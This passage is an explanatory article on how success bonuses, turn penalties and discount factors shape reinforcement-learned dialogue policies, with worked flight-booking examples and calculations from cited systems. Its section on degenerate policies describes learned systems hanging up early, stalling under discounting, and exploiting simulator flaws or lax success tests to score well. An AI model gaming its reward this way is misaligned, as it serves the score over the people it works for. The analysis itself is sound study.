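# How turn penalties and success bonuses shaped learned dialogue policies

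## How a dialogue system learns what to say from a reward

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a person, by voice or in text, to complete a specific task, such as finding a flight or booking a table. Its dialogue manager picks the system's next action at each point in the conversation, following a rule called the dialogue policy. Designers long wrote that rule by hand. From 1997 on, starting with the flight-information work of Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, researchers also produced it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more.

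The designer of such a system specifies a reward for the outcome of a call, but never the right reply to a given answer. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives a practical reason for this. People can mark which recorded calls succeeded, but nobody knows which system action at each step was best for the whole call. Everything the system does follows from the reward, the callers it was trained with and the learning algorithm.

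### One call with a misheard city

Suppose a woman calls a dialogue system to book a flight from Boston to New York on Friday. Before it can search for flights, the system needs three pieces of information, called slots (departure city, destination and date). Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found that almost every system they surveyed had this "slot-filling" task, in which the system collects the user's constraints, retrieves matching items from a database and presents them.

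A dialogue system asks a caller where she is flying from. She answers "Boston", but the speech recogniser returns "Austin". Nothing in the system marks this as an error, so the policy has to choose its next action using a wrong value. It can accept Austin and ask for the destination. It can ask "Did you say Austin?", which is explicit confirmation and uses a turn only to check the value. Or it can ask "And where do you want to fly to from Austin?", which is implicit confirmation and takes no extra turn when the value is right. When the value is wrong, the caller has to notice, object and perhaps answer the new question at the same time. The earlier studies that Schatzmann and colleagues reviewed found implicit confirmation quicker but, for this reason, riskier. Both kinds of confirmation are forms of grounding, which means establishing that system and user have understood the same thing.

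Suppose the system explicitly asks the caller to confirm the departure city. She says "No, Boston", and this time the recogniser identifies the city correctly. The system then asks for the destination while repeating Boston, asks for the date while repeating New York, presents a Friday flight and ends the call.

Presenting and closing are actions like any other, so unless a rule forbids it, the policy can take them at any moment, even before it has a departure city. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) describes a benchmark built on the PyDial toolkit. Its system has three actions for each slot (request it, confirm it, offer a choice of values) and five general ones, including a goodbye. The toolkit also has "action masks", hand-written rules that block some actions in some situations,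 and the benchmark includes tasks with the masks switched off.

### The call as a decision process

The mathematical model behind nearly all this work is the Markov decision process, and the call supplies each of its parts.

The state is what the system keeps about the conversation so far. Schatzmann and colleagues describe a common choice, which gives each slot, such as the departure city, one of three statuses: unknown, known or confirmed. With three slots, that makes 27 states. The action a is the system's next move. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′. If the departure city is "known" and the recogniser is right four times in five, an explicit confirmation leads to "confirmed" with probability 0.8 and, say, back to "unknown" with probability 0.2. The reward r is the number the system receives after the action. The policy π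 assigns an action to every state.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The designer has to make this true by including the relevant history in the state. For example, if the system should behave differently after a caller has repeated a city three times, the state has to include a count of attempts, because the policy has no other memory.

The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole call, and learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight:

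R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

where T is the number of turns. With γ = 1 a payment at the end of a call counts in full. With γ = 0.99, the value in Casanueva and colleagues' benchmark, a payment of 20 on the sixth turn counts as 19.02, and on the twenty-fifth turn as 15.71. A discount factor below 1 therefore adds a mild charge for length to whatever charge the designer has written in.

Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In Q-learning, one of the simplest, each turn of each training call adjusts one estimate:

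Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The bracket contains the reward just received plus the best estimate available from the next state, and α sets how far the old estimate moves towards that sum. Over many calls, these updates spread the reward given at the end of a call back to the earlier questions that made it possible. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, because otherwise it would never retry actions it had rated poorly early on.

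A state with the status "known" hides the trouble in this particular call, because it is the same state whether the caller said Austin or not. The partially observable version of the model deals with that. The true state now includes what the caller wants, the system cannot see it, and in its place the system holds a belief state, a probability for each possibility. Say the recogniser's output leaves Austin at 0.6 and Boston at 0.4. The system asks "Did you say Austin?" and the recogniser returns "no". If a yes or no comes through correctly 95 times in 100, Bayes' rule gives

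P(Austin) = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

and Boston rises to about 0.93. One turn has bought a large gain in certainty, and a policy that acts on beliefs can weigh that gain against the price of the turn. Frampton and Lemon judged in 2009 that nobody could compute exactly optimal behaviour in this model for dialogue problems of realistic size. Casanueva and colleagues take the usual way round: they treat the list of probabilities as the state of an ordinary, if continuous, decision process and learn an approximate policy on it.

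### Why the caller in training is a program

Learning by trial and error takes a great many dialogues. Schatzmann and colleagues write that even trivial problems have more than 100,000 state-action combinations, and they cite one project with a state space on the order of 10⁸⁷. At the time, a typical annotated collection held about a thousand dialogues. Some early researchers nevertheless estimated the transition probabilities from recorded calls and used them to compute a policy, but recordings only cover the actions the old system took. Training the system on the public is hardly better, since it would spend its first weeks taking actions that, as Frampton and Lemon note, are mostly unreasonable.

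A dialogue system can be trained with a user simulator, a program that plays the caller. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the widespread agenda-based kind. This simulator draws a random goal at the start of each call, hides it from the dialogue manager, and keeps a stack of things still to say, from which it answers by fixed rules. The two programs usually exchange coded acts, such as "inform: destination = New York", instead of speech, and a separate error model corrupts some of these acts to imitate a bad speech recogniser. Casanueva and colleagues ran their simulator at error rates of 0, 15 and 30 per cent, and trained each learner on 4,000 simulated dialogues for their main results.

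A policy trained on a simulator fits the simulator, but not necessarily people. Kwan and colleagues still list the gap between simulated and real users as an obstacle, and add that it is unclear how to measure a simulator's likeness to real users.

### The standard reward

In its simplest form the usual reward has two terms, a success bonus S and a turn penalty c:

R = S − cT if the user's task was completed
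R = −cT if it was not

Many designers add a failure penalty F, so that an unsuccessful call scores −F − cT. Kwan and colleagues found that most of the work they surveyed used this form, with a large reward for success, a large penalty for failure and a small penalty per turn to encourage shorter dialogues. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) instead sets F to zero, as do Casanueva and colleagues, who use S = 20 and c = 1 and cut every dialogue off at 25 turns, so the worst possible score is −25.

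With those numbers the call above is easy to score. Count each system action, together with any reply, as one turn. The system asked for the departure city, confirmed it, asked for the destination, asked for the date, presented a flight and closed. That is six turns and a success:

R = 20 − 6 = 14

Now let a hastier policy take the same call. It accepts "Austin", asks for the destination and the date, presents a flight from Austin to New York, and closes. That is five turns and a failure:

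R = 0 − 5 = −5

If the recogniser had returned "Boston" at first, the hasty policy would have scored 15. The careful one would still have scored 14, because it would have used a turn to confirm a city that was already right. The explicit question therefore lowers the score by one point when the recogniser is right and raises it by nineteen when the recogniser makes the error in this example. Which policy scores higher on average depends on how often the recogniser errs.

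The reward depends on whether the dialogue was "completed", so someone has to define a test for that. This is fairly simple in a simulation, because the program stores the caller's goal. *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (2017) counts a dialogue as successful if the slot values in the system's record completely match the goal and the system has supplied every item the user asked for. A dialogue in which the system wrongly records Austin as the departure city fails that test, even if the simulated caller seems content.

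The sizes of S and c are less well justified. Frampton and Lemon remark that researchers set the weights "in a fairly ad hoc manner".

### Three sources of a degenerate policy

A degenerate policy scores well on the stated reward, or better than other policies during training, through behaviour the designer did not want. The clearest example is premature closing, where the system ends the conversation or gives a final answer before it could have completed the task. The same unwanted behaviour can arise in three ways, which need different fixes.

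Hanging up at once may be the optimal policy for the stated reward. A system that ends the invented call on its first turn scores −1, which is better than the −5 the hasty policy gets when it fails. If the line were so poor that no call ever succeeded, every question would only lower the score, and no policy could do better than hanging up immediately. More training would only reinforce that policy, and replacing simulated callers with real ones on the same bad line would not change the result. To prevent the behaviour, the designer has to change the reward or remove the system's ability to hang up.

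Closing at once may instead be a stage that training passes through or gets stuck in. At the start the system acts mostly at random and rarely completes a task. Its estimates for asking questions fall towards the total penalty for a long failed call, while its estimate for closing at once stays at −1, so closing looks best even on a line where a patient policy would average well above zero. Kwan and colleagues name rare early successes and a reward that arrives only at the end as causes of slow learning. Exploration can get the system out of this stage, but designers usually reduce exploration as training goes on. Suppose that ε has fallen to 0.05 and closing has the highest estimate in every state. Even the hasty five-turn call needs four other actions before closing. The chance of four random choices in a row is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, and the chance that they are the right four is lower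 still.

A learned policy is not optimal if another policy earns more from the same reward and the same callers. Casanueva and colleagues' results include a clear example. On their laptop-shopping task, with no recognition errors and the masks off, a learning algorithm called A2C reached a success rate of 26.8 per cent and an average reward of −5.0, while a hand-written policy reached 97.0 per cent and 11.7. A2C did not fail by hanging up early, since its two averages imply calls of about ten turns. By the reward formula alone, a system that said goodbye on the first turn would have scored higher.

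Finally, the policy may exploit a flaw in the simulator or in the success test. Its behaviour can then be the best available in training, so searching for a higher-scoring policy will not expose the problem, but it would lose its advantage with human callers or an accurate success test. Schatzmann and colleagues found that the policies they examined all tried to fill every open slot in a single turn. In their illustration, the system asks for origin, destination, date, time, airline and seat together, and the simulated user answers all six. At c = 1, asking these questions in one turn instead of six reduces the turn penalty by five points per call. None of the simulators modelled well how far callers cooperate or the extra misunderstandings that asking so much at once would cause. Schatzmann and colleagues expected these policies to do much worse with human users but had not tested this.

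A flawed success test works in the same way. According to Frampton and Lemon, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's flight system counted a call as successful once it had presented any data, which did no harm in a simulation without recognition errors. If the misheard city is put back in, the flight from Austin scores 15 under that test.

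## Choosing the reward terms and their sizes

### What counts as success

The booking from Austin earns the success bonus under one test of success but not under another, so the designer has to choose a test before choosing any numbers. The main decision is who or what judges whether the call succeeded.

A program can judge whether a call succeeded by comparing the system's record with the simulated caller's goal. This costs nothing to run, but it needs a simulator whose callers have particular values in mind. Henderson and colleagues built simulators from recorded travel calls, and their simulated callers indicate that they have given a destination city but never which one. Frampton and Lemon trained their systems on such simulators. They had no city to compare, so they gave the bonus when the system searched the database with every slot confirmed, reasoning that a confirmed value is more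 likely to be right. A policy trained this way can never learn which slots are safe to leave unconfirmed, because a call with an unconfirmed slot never earns the bonus.

The reward can instead come from callers' opinions. For a train-timetable system, Singh and colleagues (1999) based it on a survey question, scoring 1 if the caller would use the system again, 0 for "maybe" and −1 for "no". Such an answer can reflect annoyance that a test of the booking would miss, but it also depends on things the policy doesn't control, such as the quality of the speech recogniser. In the same work, which used 146 recorded dialogues, the results were very similar whether the reward was based on actual completion or on the caller's belief that the task was complete. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who can only collect opinions, though a caller who doesn't notice the wrong city on the ticket will still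 report a success.

The designer must also choose whether to reward only complete success or partial success as well. When Henderson and colleagues tested their policy in simulation, they gave 25 points for each filled slot and another 25 if the system had confirmed it. With four slots, a complete call scores 200 before the turn penalty, and a call that fills and confirms only three scores 150, although an incomplete booking is of little use to a traveller. Frampton and Lemon preferred an all-or-nothing reward. They found that it made learning faster with simulated callers who could always supply every value eventually. If some callers don't know their travel date, an all-or-nothing reward gives a nearly finished call no more credit than a hopeless one.

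Some tasks have no natural pass mark. English and Heeman (2005) trained two programs to agree on five pieces of furniture for a room, each with private preferences, and rewarded the quality of the agreed solution minus a penalty for length. Tetreault and Litman (2006) worked on a physics tutor and tested 20 students before and after the session to measure how much each had learned. They gave +100 to every dialogue of the ten students who gained most and −100 to every dialogue of the other ten. Ranking the students avoids the need for a pass mark, but half of them count as failures however much they all learned.

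### What failure costs

A designer can pay for success, charge for failure, or do both. Scheffler and Young (2002), who built a cinema information system, used only a failure penalty and a turn penalty. In the simplest case this choice matters less than it seems. Take the standard reward without discounting, and add the failure penalty F to the score of every call:

success: S − cT becomes (S + F) − cT
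failure: −F − cT becomes −cT

Adding the same amount to the reward for every call leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For a given turn penalty, a bonus of 20 with no failure penalty, a bonus of 10 with a penalty of 10, and a penalty of 20 with no bonus therefore all have the same optimal policy. Multiplying every reward term by the same positive number also leaves the ranking unchanged. The reward terms therefore affect the optimal policy only through the ratio (S + F)/c, where S is the success bonus, F is the failure penalty and c is the penalty per turn. This ratio is the number of extra turns worth taking to turn a certain failure into a certain success.

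Training can still differ under equivalent rewards. If the system's value estimates start at zero and every reward is negative, untried actions look better than tried ones, so the system will explore more at first.

When a call can fail in more than one way, designers must choose the failure penalties separately. Frampton and Lemon's 2006 system subtracted 50 points for transferring the caller to a human operator, 75 for searching the database with unconfirmed slots, and 100 if the simulated caller hung up. With a success bonus of 100 and a penalty of 5 per turn, a transfer on the first turn scores −55, the same as a successful call that lasts 31 turns. Transferring the caller is therefore a last resort, but still better than searching with unconfirmed slots.

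Giving different failures the same penalty can make an action useless. Paek and Chickering (2005) trained a voice-controlled web browser in sessions of at most three system turns. According to Frampton and Lemon, the reward was +100 for executing the right command and −100 for either executing a wrong one or apologising and giving up. On the third turn, the system could only execute its best guess or give up. Executing the guess had the higher expected reward whenever it had any chance of being right, so an optimal policy would execute even a command that was 99 per cent likely to be wrong. If the penalty for giving up had been 50, executing the guess would have had the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right was above 25 per cent.

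### What a turn costs

The turn penalty determines how much of the caller's time a lower risk of failure is worth. With a success reward of S = 20, a failure reward of F = 0 and a turn penalty of c = 1, adding one turn to every call is worthwhile if it raises the success rate by more than five percentage points. With the same turn penalty and the 200 points available under Henderson and colleagues' test reward, the threshold is half a percentage point.

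Some designers do not penalize turns. Singh and colleagues (2002), whose system suggested leisure activities in New Jersey, gave +1 for a completed task and −1 otherwise. This avoids having to decide how many questions a success is worth. Without discounting, however, a call that succeeds after a dozen needless questions scores the same as one that succeeds at once. Hand-written rules can limit this problem, and Singh and colleagues let the program learn only certain choices.

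Another option is to penalize only the turns that repair the conversation. Paek and Chickering subtracted 75 each time the browser asked the user to confirm or repeat a command. A dialogue with one such question before the right command scored 25, and a dialogue with two scored −50. They assumed that people giving short commands have little patience for repairs, and they limited dialogues to three turns for the same reason. Penalties like these are harder to justify for a booking system that must ask for a departure city, a destination and a date, because its callers expect several questions.

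In his 2006 position paper *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Paek objected to using one fixed turn penalty for all users. A caller who wants to buy a ticket may value a short conversation, while one exploring holiday prices may want a longer one. He suggested lowering the penalty once the system recognises that a caller is exploring, or learning separate policies for different types of user. Either option needs more training data or a larger state, and the system can misjudge the caller's purpose.

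The size of c also determines how clearly the scores show a difference in call length. Frampton and Lemon compared three learned policies that always filled and confirmed all four slots in simulation, so only call length separated their scores. The policies averaged 8.84, 9.25 and 9.7 system turns. Under Frampton and Lemon's own reward, with a bonus of 100 and a turn penalty of 5, they score 55.8, 53.8 and 51.5. Under the test reward of Henderson and colleagues, the best policy scored 191.16 (200 minus its 8.84 turns), and the worst would score 190.3. A reader who saw only the second set of scores could easily miss the improvement.

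### Database look-ups and long answers

A turn penalty charges the same for "Which day?" as for reading out forty flights. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert dealt with this in their flight system by using a weighted sum of four terms. In the form of a reward to maximise, it is

R = −w₁T − w₂N_r − w₃f(N_p) + w₄G

where T is the number of turns, N_r the expected number of records retrieved from the database, N_p the number of records presented to the caller, and G the success measure. The function f is zero up to some reasonable number of records and rises steeply beyond it. That number depends on the medium: a caller can remember only a few flights from a spoken list but can scan many more on a screen.

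Suppose 40 flights match the woman's request for Boston to New York on Friday. If the system loses one point per turn and nothing for presenting flights, it loses one point by reading out all 40 and two by first asking whether she prefers the morning. The policy would read out the list. Now add a penalty of one point for each flight presented after the third. The system loses 38 points by reading out all 40. If it asks first and the answer leaves five flights, it loses four points, two for the turns and two for the extra flights, so the policy would ask first.

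Levin and colleagues' system learned a policy that asked for the origin, destination and airline, then searched. If it found too many flights, it asked for another constraint, such as the departure time. If it found none, it offered to relax a constraint. The policy took no account of the number of matching flights while asking its first questions, a limitation the reward could not fix, so it kept asking even when the answers so far left one flight or none.

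Designers have a reason to penalize look-ups if the search is slow or the service charges per query, but not if the database is small and local. The penalty for long answers is also unnecessary if the policy has no action for reading out a list. In the benchmark of Casanueva and colleagues, for example, the system answers mainly by offering one venue that matches the most probable value of each slot.

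Each added term brings another weight to set, and some terms are hard to interpret. In Pietquin and Renals (2002), the reward for a system that sold computers included the number of database accesses, the number of records presented and the recogniser's confidence in the user's last utterance. The policy learned to ask first for values that the recogniser handled well, such as the memory size, and later for the brand. That order makes sense, but it could have come from the simulated recognition errors, the confidence term or both. The reward also contained "a function of the modeled user's satisfaction". According to Frampton and Lemon, the paper gives no details of this function, so the reward can't be recalculated from the published description.

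### The discount factor and the maximum length

Paek notes that a discount factor γ, besides favouring short calls, can represent a probability of 1 − γ that the caller hangs up at any given turn. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.99 means a one per cent chance of a hang-up at each turn, or about 22 per cent over 25 turns. A designer could estimate the hang-up rate from records of earlier calls and use it to set γ, which makes the discount factor one of the easier settings to base on data.

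How much discounting adds to the turn penalty depends on γ. With a bonus of 20, delaying success from the sixth turn to the seventh reduces the discounted bonus by 0.19 points at γ = 0.99, 0.77 at γ = 0.95 and 1.18 at γ = 0.9. The first reduction is small compared with a turn penalty of 1, but the last is larger than the penalty. A designer who wants c to determine how much an extra turn lowers the return should keep γ close to 1.

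Discounting also makes a penalty less severe the later it comes, so it can reward stalling. Consider a call that is certain to fail. If the system ends it on turn T, it pays F then. If it waits one more turn, it pays one more turn penalty but a more heavily discounted F. The return changes by

γᵀ⁻¹ [F(1 − γ) − γc]

which is positive when F/c is greater than γ/(1 − γ). That threshold is 99 for γ = 0.99 but only 19 for γ = 0.95. With F = 40, c = 1 and γ = 0.95, the best policy in a hopeless call is to keep the caller talking until the time limit. The shift between S and F described earlier is therefore safe only without discounting, or approximately safe with γ very near 1.

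Casanueva and colleagues trained their systems with γ = 0.99 but reported undiscounted scores, calculated as 20 for a success minus the number of turns. The reported score therefore differs slightly from the quantity the learning algorithms maximised, but readers can use it with the success rate to work out the average dialogue length.

The benchmark's limit of 25 turns leaves a competent policy plenty of room while stopping an incompetent one from continuing indefinitely. Without recognition errors, the benchmark's hand-written policy averages 6.0 turns on restaurants in Cambridge, which have three slots for the user's constraints, and 7.7 turns on laptops, which have eleven. When the simulated users volunteer little and the error rate is 15 per cent, the laptop dialogues average about 11.5 turns. A limit too close to the normal length would turn slow successes into failures and so implicitly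 penalise careful questions.

The success bonus should also be set with the turn limit in mind. Under the benchmark's reward, a success on turn 21 scores −1, the same as saying goodbye on turn 1, and a success on turn 25 scores −5. A designer who wants every success to score higher than an immediate goodbye can tie the bonus S to the maximum length L and the per-turn penalty c, for example by setting S = 2cL. With L = 25 and c = 1, the bonus is 50 and the slowest success scores 25. The drawback is that changing the turn limit, a technical setting, now also changes how heavily the reward weighs the caller's time against success. Raising L to 40 raises the bonus to 80, and with no failure penalty the gain in success rate that justifies an extra turn falls from 2 percentage points to 1.25.

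### Rewards that researchers have used

The table gives rewards from the systems discussed above. The values for the earlier systems come from Frampton and Lemon's survey. "None" in a ratio column means the system had no turn penalty to divide by.

| System | Success | Failure | Charge for length | S/c | (S + F)/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues 2002, leisure activities | +1 | −1 | 0 | none | none |
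| Paek and Chickering 2005, web browser | +100 | −100 | 75 per repair question | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Henderson and colleagues 2005, travel (test reward, four slots) | up to +200 | 0 | 1 per turn | 200 | 200 |
| Tetreault and Litman 2006, physics tutor | +100 | −100 | 0 | none | none |
| Frampton and Lemon 2006, four-slot system | +100 | −50, −75 or −100 | 5 per turn | 20 | 30 to 40 |
| Frampton and Lemon 2008, three-slot system | +100 | 0 | 5 per turn | 20 | 20 |
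| Casanueva and colleagues 2017, restaurants and laptops | +20 | 0 | 1 per turn | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows are the same reward at different scales, apart from their definitions of success and any discounting. Dividing Frampton and Lemon's numbers by five gives those of the benchmark. Across the table, S/c ranges from 1.3 to 200. Some of that range is reasonable, because a repair question disrupts a one-word browser command more than a flight booking. The difference between 20 and 200 is harder to explain by differences between tasks, since Frampton and Lemon evaluated the same policies under both ratios.

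Designers also choose whether to use the same ratio of success bonus to turn penalty for every task. Casanueva and colleagues used a bonus of 20 and a penalty of 1 per turn for both the three-slot restaurant task and the eleven-slot laptop task. A user with more constraints needs more turns to state them, so a successful laptop dialogue tends to score lower even when the system asks no unnecessary questions. Average rewards from the two tasks therefore can't be directly compared as measures of policy quality.

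### How well founded the numbers are

Frampton and Lemon's complaint that most researchers set their weights ad hoc applies to several rows of the table, including their own. Paek had made a stronger criticism three years earlier. He called the reward perhaps the most hand-crafted part of the method, and wrote that the system's behaviour is "very sensitive" to changes in it, although designers almost always set it by intuition. He worried that developers would accept a default reward without understanding it and later be puzzled by what the system did. If a customer complains about one odd action several turns into a call, a developer with hand-written rules can correct the rule that caused it. With a learned policy, the developer may have to adjust the reward, the state or the discount factor and retrain, without knowing what else will change. Paek thought many developers would do better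 to write rules they understood.

He offered this as opinion and reported no experiment that varied the weights, so it gives a reason for concern but doesn't show how large the effect is. Paek and Chickering's own browser, which used round hundreds as reward values, is an example of the practice he criticised.

In the benchmark results, the reward weights can decide which finished policy looks better. On the Cambridge restaurant task with 15 per cent errors and the action masks on, the learning algorithm GP-SARSA succeeded in 95.1 per cent of dialogues and scored 11.0, while another algorithm, DQN, succeeded in 93.4 per cent and scored 11.9. DQN scored higher because its dialogues were shorter, at about 6.8 turns against 8.0. If S/c, the ratio of the success bonus to the turn penalty, were above roughly 73 instead of 20, GP-SARSA would score higher with the same dialogues. On all four Cambridge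 tasks with recognition errors, GP-SARSA succeeded more often but DQN scored higher. This calculation leaves out any change in behaviour that might come from retraining the algorithms under a new ratio.

Paek raised the related objection that researchers often compare learned and hand-written policies by a reward that only the learned policy was trained to maximise. He argued that if the hand-written policy confirms a value whenever the recogniser's confidence is below some threshold, the researcher should first tune that threshold to the same reward. Otherwise, the difference in scores partly reflects the fact that only the learned policy was optimised for that reward.

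None of this dislodged the convention, which still prevailed in the work that Kwan and colleagues surveyed in 2022.

### Pricing the terms in money

A designer can set every reward term in dollars instead of choosing round numbers. Suppose each flight the system books saves the airline a five-dollar call to an agent. A turn takes 12 seconds, and the designer values the caller's time at 15 dollars an hour, so each turn costs five cents. The ratio S/c is then 100. A call that ends without a booking goes to an agent and earns nothing, but a wrong ticket costs 20 dollars to undo, so (S + F)/c is 500 for a wrong ticket.

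These invented prices change the decision about the misheard city. Asking "Did you say Boston?" costs five cents and, if a confirmation always catches the error, prevents a loss of 25 dollars when the recogniser is wrong. The question is therefore worth asking if the recogniser errs more than once in 500 calls. With a bonus of 20, a turn penalty of 1 and no failure penalty, it is worth asking only if the recogniser errs more than once in 20 calls.

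Designers can also run the calculation backwards to check a conventional reward. If a success is worth five dollars and the success bonus is 20 times the turn penalty, each turn costs 25 cents. At 12 seconds a turn, that values the caller's time at 75 dollars an hour. A designer who finds that figure too high has a specific reason to lower the turn penalty, and can explain the change to someone who has never heard of reinforcement learning. This partly answers Paek's objection that developers can't judge what the numbers mean.

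The sizes of the reward terms remain open to dispute, mainly over whether to count the caller's time and irritation as well as the airline's expenses, such as paying the agent. If the airline counts only its own expenses, the turn penalty shrinks to the cost of keeping a phone line open, and the best policy may ask many questions to avoid a rare refund. Including the caller's time and irritation means someone has to estimate them, either by assumption or by asking callers.

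## Calculating what a given set of weights will favour

A designer can work out much of the behaviour that a set of weights will produce before any training, whether the weights come from a price list or from intuition. The designer lists policies the system could learn, including unwanted ones, and calculates which has the highest expected score. For a large system the list will be incomplete, but even with a short one the designer can discover that hanging up scores higher than every intended policy.

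### Asking for a day and a month

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert worked through a very small case in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). Their system fills in a form with two slots, a day and a month. It can ask for the day, the month or both at once, or it can submit the form and close. A draft textbook chapter, *Dialogue and Conversational Agents*, counts 411 states: 366 complete dates, 12 months without a day, 31 days without a month, a start state and an end state. The costs don't depend on which date the caller gives, so the calculation only has to distinguish between an empty form, a form with one slot filled and a complete form.

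The example uses costs instead of rewards, so the best policy has the lowest expected total. Every action, including closing, adds Wi to the total. At the end, each wrong value adds We and each empty slot adds Wf. The recogniser gets a value wrong with probability p1 if the system asked for it separately, and p2 if it asked for both values together. p2 is normally higher, because callers can answer "Which date?" in more ways than "Which month?".

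The expected costs of the three obvious policies are:

closing at once: Wi + 2Wf
one combined question, then closing: 2Wi + 2p2We
two separate questions, then closing: 3Wi + 2p1We

In this example, the penalty is 5 for a wrong value and 3 for an empty slot. The recogniser makes errors 5 per cent of the time after a separate question and 20 per cent after the combined one. Only the penalty for an action varies in this table.

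| Wi | Closing at once | Combined question | Separate questions | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 2 | separate questions |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 | separate questions |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 | combined question |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 9.5 | combined question |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | tie |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | 15.5 | closing at once |

When Wi is below 1.5, the optimal policy asks separate questions, because their total penalty of 3Wi + 0.5 is less than the combined question's 2Wi + 2. Between 1.5 and 4, it asks the combined question. Above 4, submitting an empty form has the lowest penalty, Wi + 6, so the policy does that without asking the caller anything.

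If errors in the two slots are independent, separate questions produce a fully correct date in 90 per cent of calls and the combined question in 64 per cent. Raising Wi from 1.4 to 1.6 therefore lowers accuracy by 26 percentage points, but raising it from 1.6 to 3.9 doesn't change the optimal policy. A designer who tries two values of Wi and sees no difference can't conclude that the weight is harmless.

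A bad telephone line, like a high turn penalty, can make it best to close the dialogue at once. With Wi = 1, this gives the lowest total penalty when p1 is above 0.4 and p2 is above 0.5. At these error rates, a wrong value is so likely, and penalised so much more heavily than an empty slot, that asking isn't worth the extra turn.

### A rule for submitting an empty form, and where it fails

It is easiest to see where the hang-up comes from by starting with the last decision. Suppose the system already has the day. If it closes now, it pays Wf for the missing month. If it asks for the month first, it pays Wi for the question and, on average, p1We for errors. It should leave the slot empty if

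Wf < Wi + p1We

Levin and Pieraccini's 1997 paper, the first to treat dialogue as a Markov decision process, applies this condition to the whole form. Submitting it empty is optimal if the penalty for an empty slot (Wf) is smaller than the penalty for a question (Wi) plus the expected penalty for errors. Barzilay's 2004 lecture slides, *Dialogue Systems*, rearrange the condition so that submitting at once is optimal when the error rate for separate questions exceeds (Wf − Wi)/We, where We is the penalty for an error.

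The condition is exact when one slot is already filled, and also for an empty form if the system can only ask separate questions. Asking for the day and then closing has a cost of 2Wi + Wf + p1We. This is the average of the costs of closing at once and asking both questions, so it can never be lower than both.

The trouble is the combined question, which the condition leaves out. Take a question cost of 1, an error cost of 5, an empty-slot cost of 1.1, and error rates of 0.05 for separate questions and 0.1 for the combined one. A question plus its expected error costs 1.25, more than the empty slot, so by the 1997 rule the system should hang up. But closing at once costs 3.2 and the combined question only 3.0. (Separate questions cost 3.5.)

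A combined question spreads the penalty for one turn over two slots, so the expected penalty per slot is Wi/2 + p2We. Closing at once is optimal only if Wf, the penalty for an empty slot, is below both this figure and the expected penalty for a separate question. In the example these two figures are 1.0 and 1.25, so closing at once is not optimal when Wf is 1.1. For a larger form, a question that covers k slots has a penalty of Wi/k per slot plus its own expected error penalty, and the designer has to check every such question the system can ask.

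With the numbers in the table above, hanging up becomes optimal at Wi = 2.75 under the 1997 rule, but at Wi = 4 under the full comparison. Suppose a designer sets Wi to 3 and finds that the trained system hangs up. If she used the rule, she would conclude that the weights caused this and change them. But the full comparison shows that the optimal policy is to ask the combined question, so the problem must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the training.

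Anyone reusing the published formulas should rederive them, because both teaching versions of the example contain slips. The textbook chapter describes the third cost term as counting the slots that are filled. If a programmer implemented that, closing at once would cost only Wi and would always be optimal. The chapter also reverses the sign in its condition for preferring separate questions. The correct condition is

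p2 − p1 > Wi/(2We)

so the improvement in accuracy has to justify the extra turn. In Barzilay's diagram, the policy with the combined question pays for one action when it should pay for two. With the numbers used here, that missing turn would make the combined question cheaper than closing at once however high Wi was, and the calculation would never warn of a hang-up.

### Break-even rules for the standard reward

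The same comparison works for a success bonus S, a failure penalty F and a turn penalty c. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its calls last T turns on average, its expected score is

E[R] = pS − (1 − p)F − cT = p(S + F) − F − cT

Compare two policies, A and B. The term −F is the same for both and drops out, so B is better if

(p_B − p_A)(S + F) > c(T_B − T_A)

One more turn therefore increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than c/(S + F). With S = 20, c = 1 and F = 0, this threshold is five percentage points. A failure penalty of 20 would halve it to 2.5.

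To see when the system should give up, suppose that closing now means certain failure, while carrying on takes m more turns, including the closing one, and succeeds with probability p. Closing now scores −F − c from this point on, and carrying on scores p(S + F) − F − cm. Carrying on is better if

p > (m − 1)c/(S + F)

The turns already used don't enter the calculation, since their penalty applies whether or not the system hangs up. With the 20-to-1 reward, a plan with six turns to go needs a 25 per cent chance of success to be worth continuing, while one with three turns to go needs only 10 per cent. For a given chance of success, then, hanging up is most attractive at the start of a call, when all the turn penalties are still to come.

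The rule also shows how far A2C fell short on the benchmark's laptop task. With calls of about 10.4 turns, A2C would have needed a success rate of about 47 per cent to match a system that said goodbye on the first turn, but its actual rate was 26.8 per cent.

Applying the one-turn rule to each question in isolation can mislead a designer when only a complete booking counts as success. A system that closes after asking for the departure city always fails, and so does one that closes after asking for the departure city and the destination. Neither question raises the chance of success by itself, so the rule would reject both, even though asking them along with the third question raises it greatly. The designer has to compare whole plans for the rest of the call instead. The day-and-month form doesn't have this problem because each slot is scored separately.

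### Working out the plans for a flight booking

Return to the three-slot flight booking, and suppose that the recogniser gets each city or date right with probability q, independently. The hasty policy, which confirms nothing, takes five turns and succeeds with probability q³, so at S = 20, c = 1 and F = 0 it beats hanging up if

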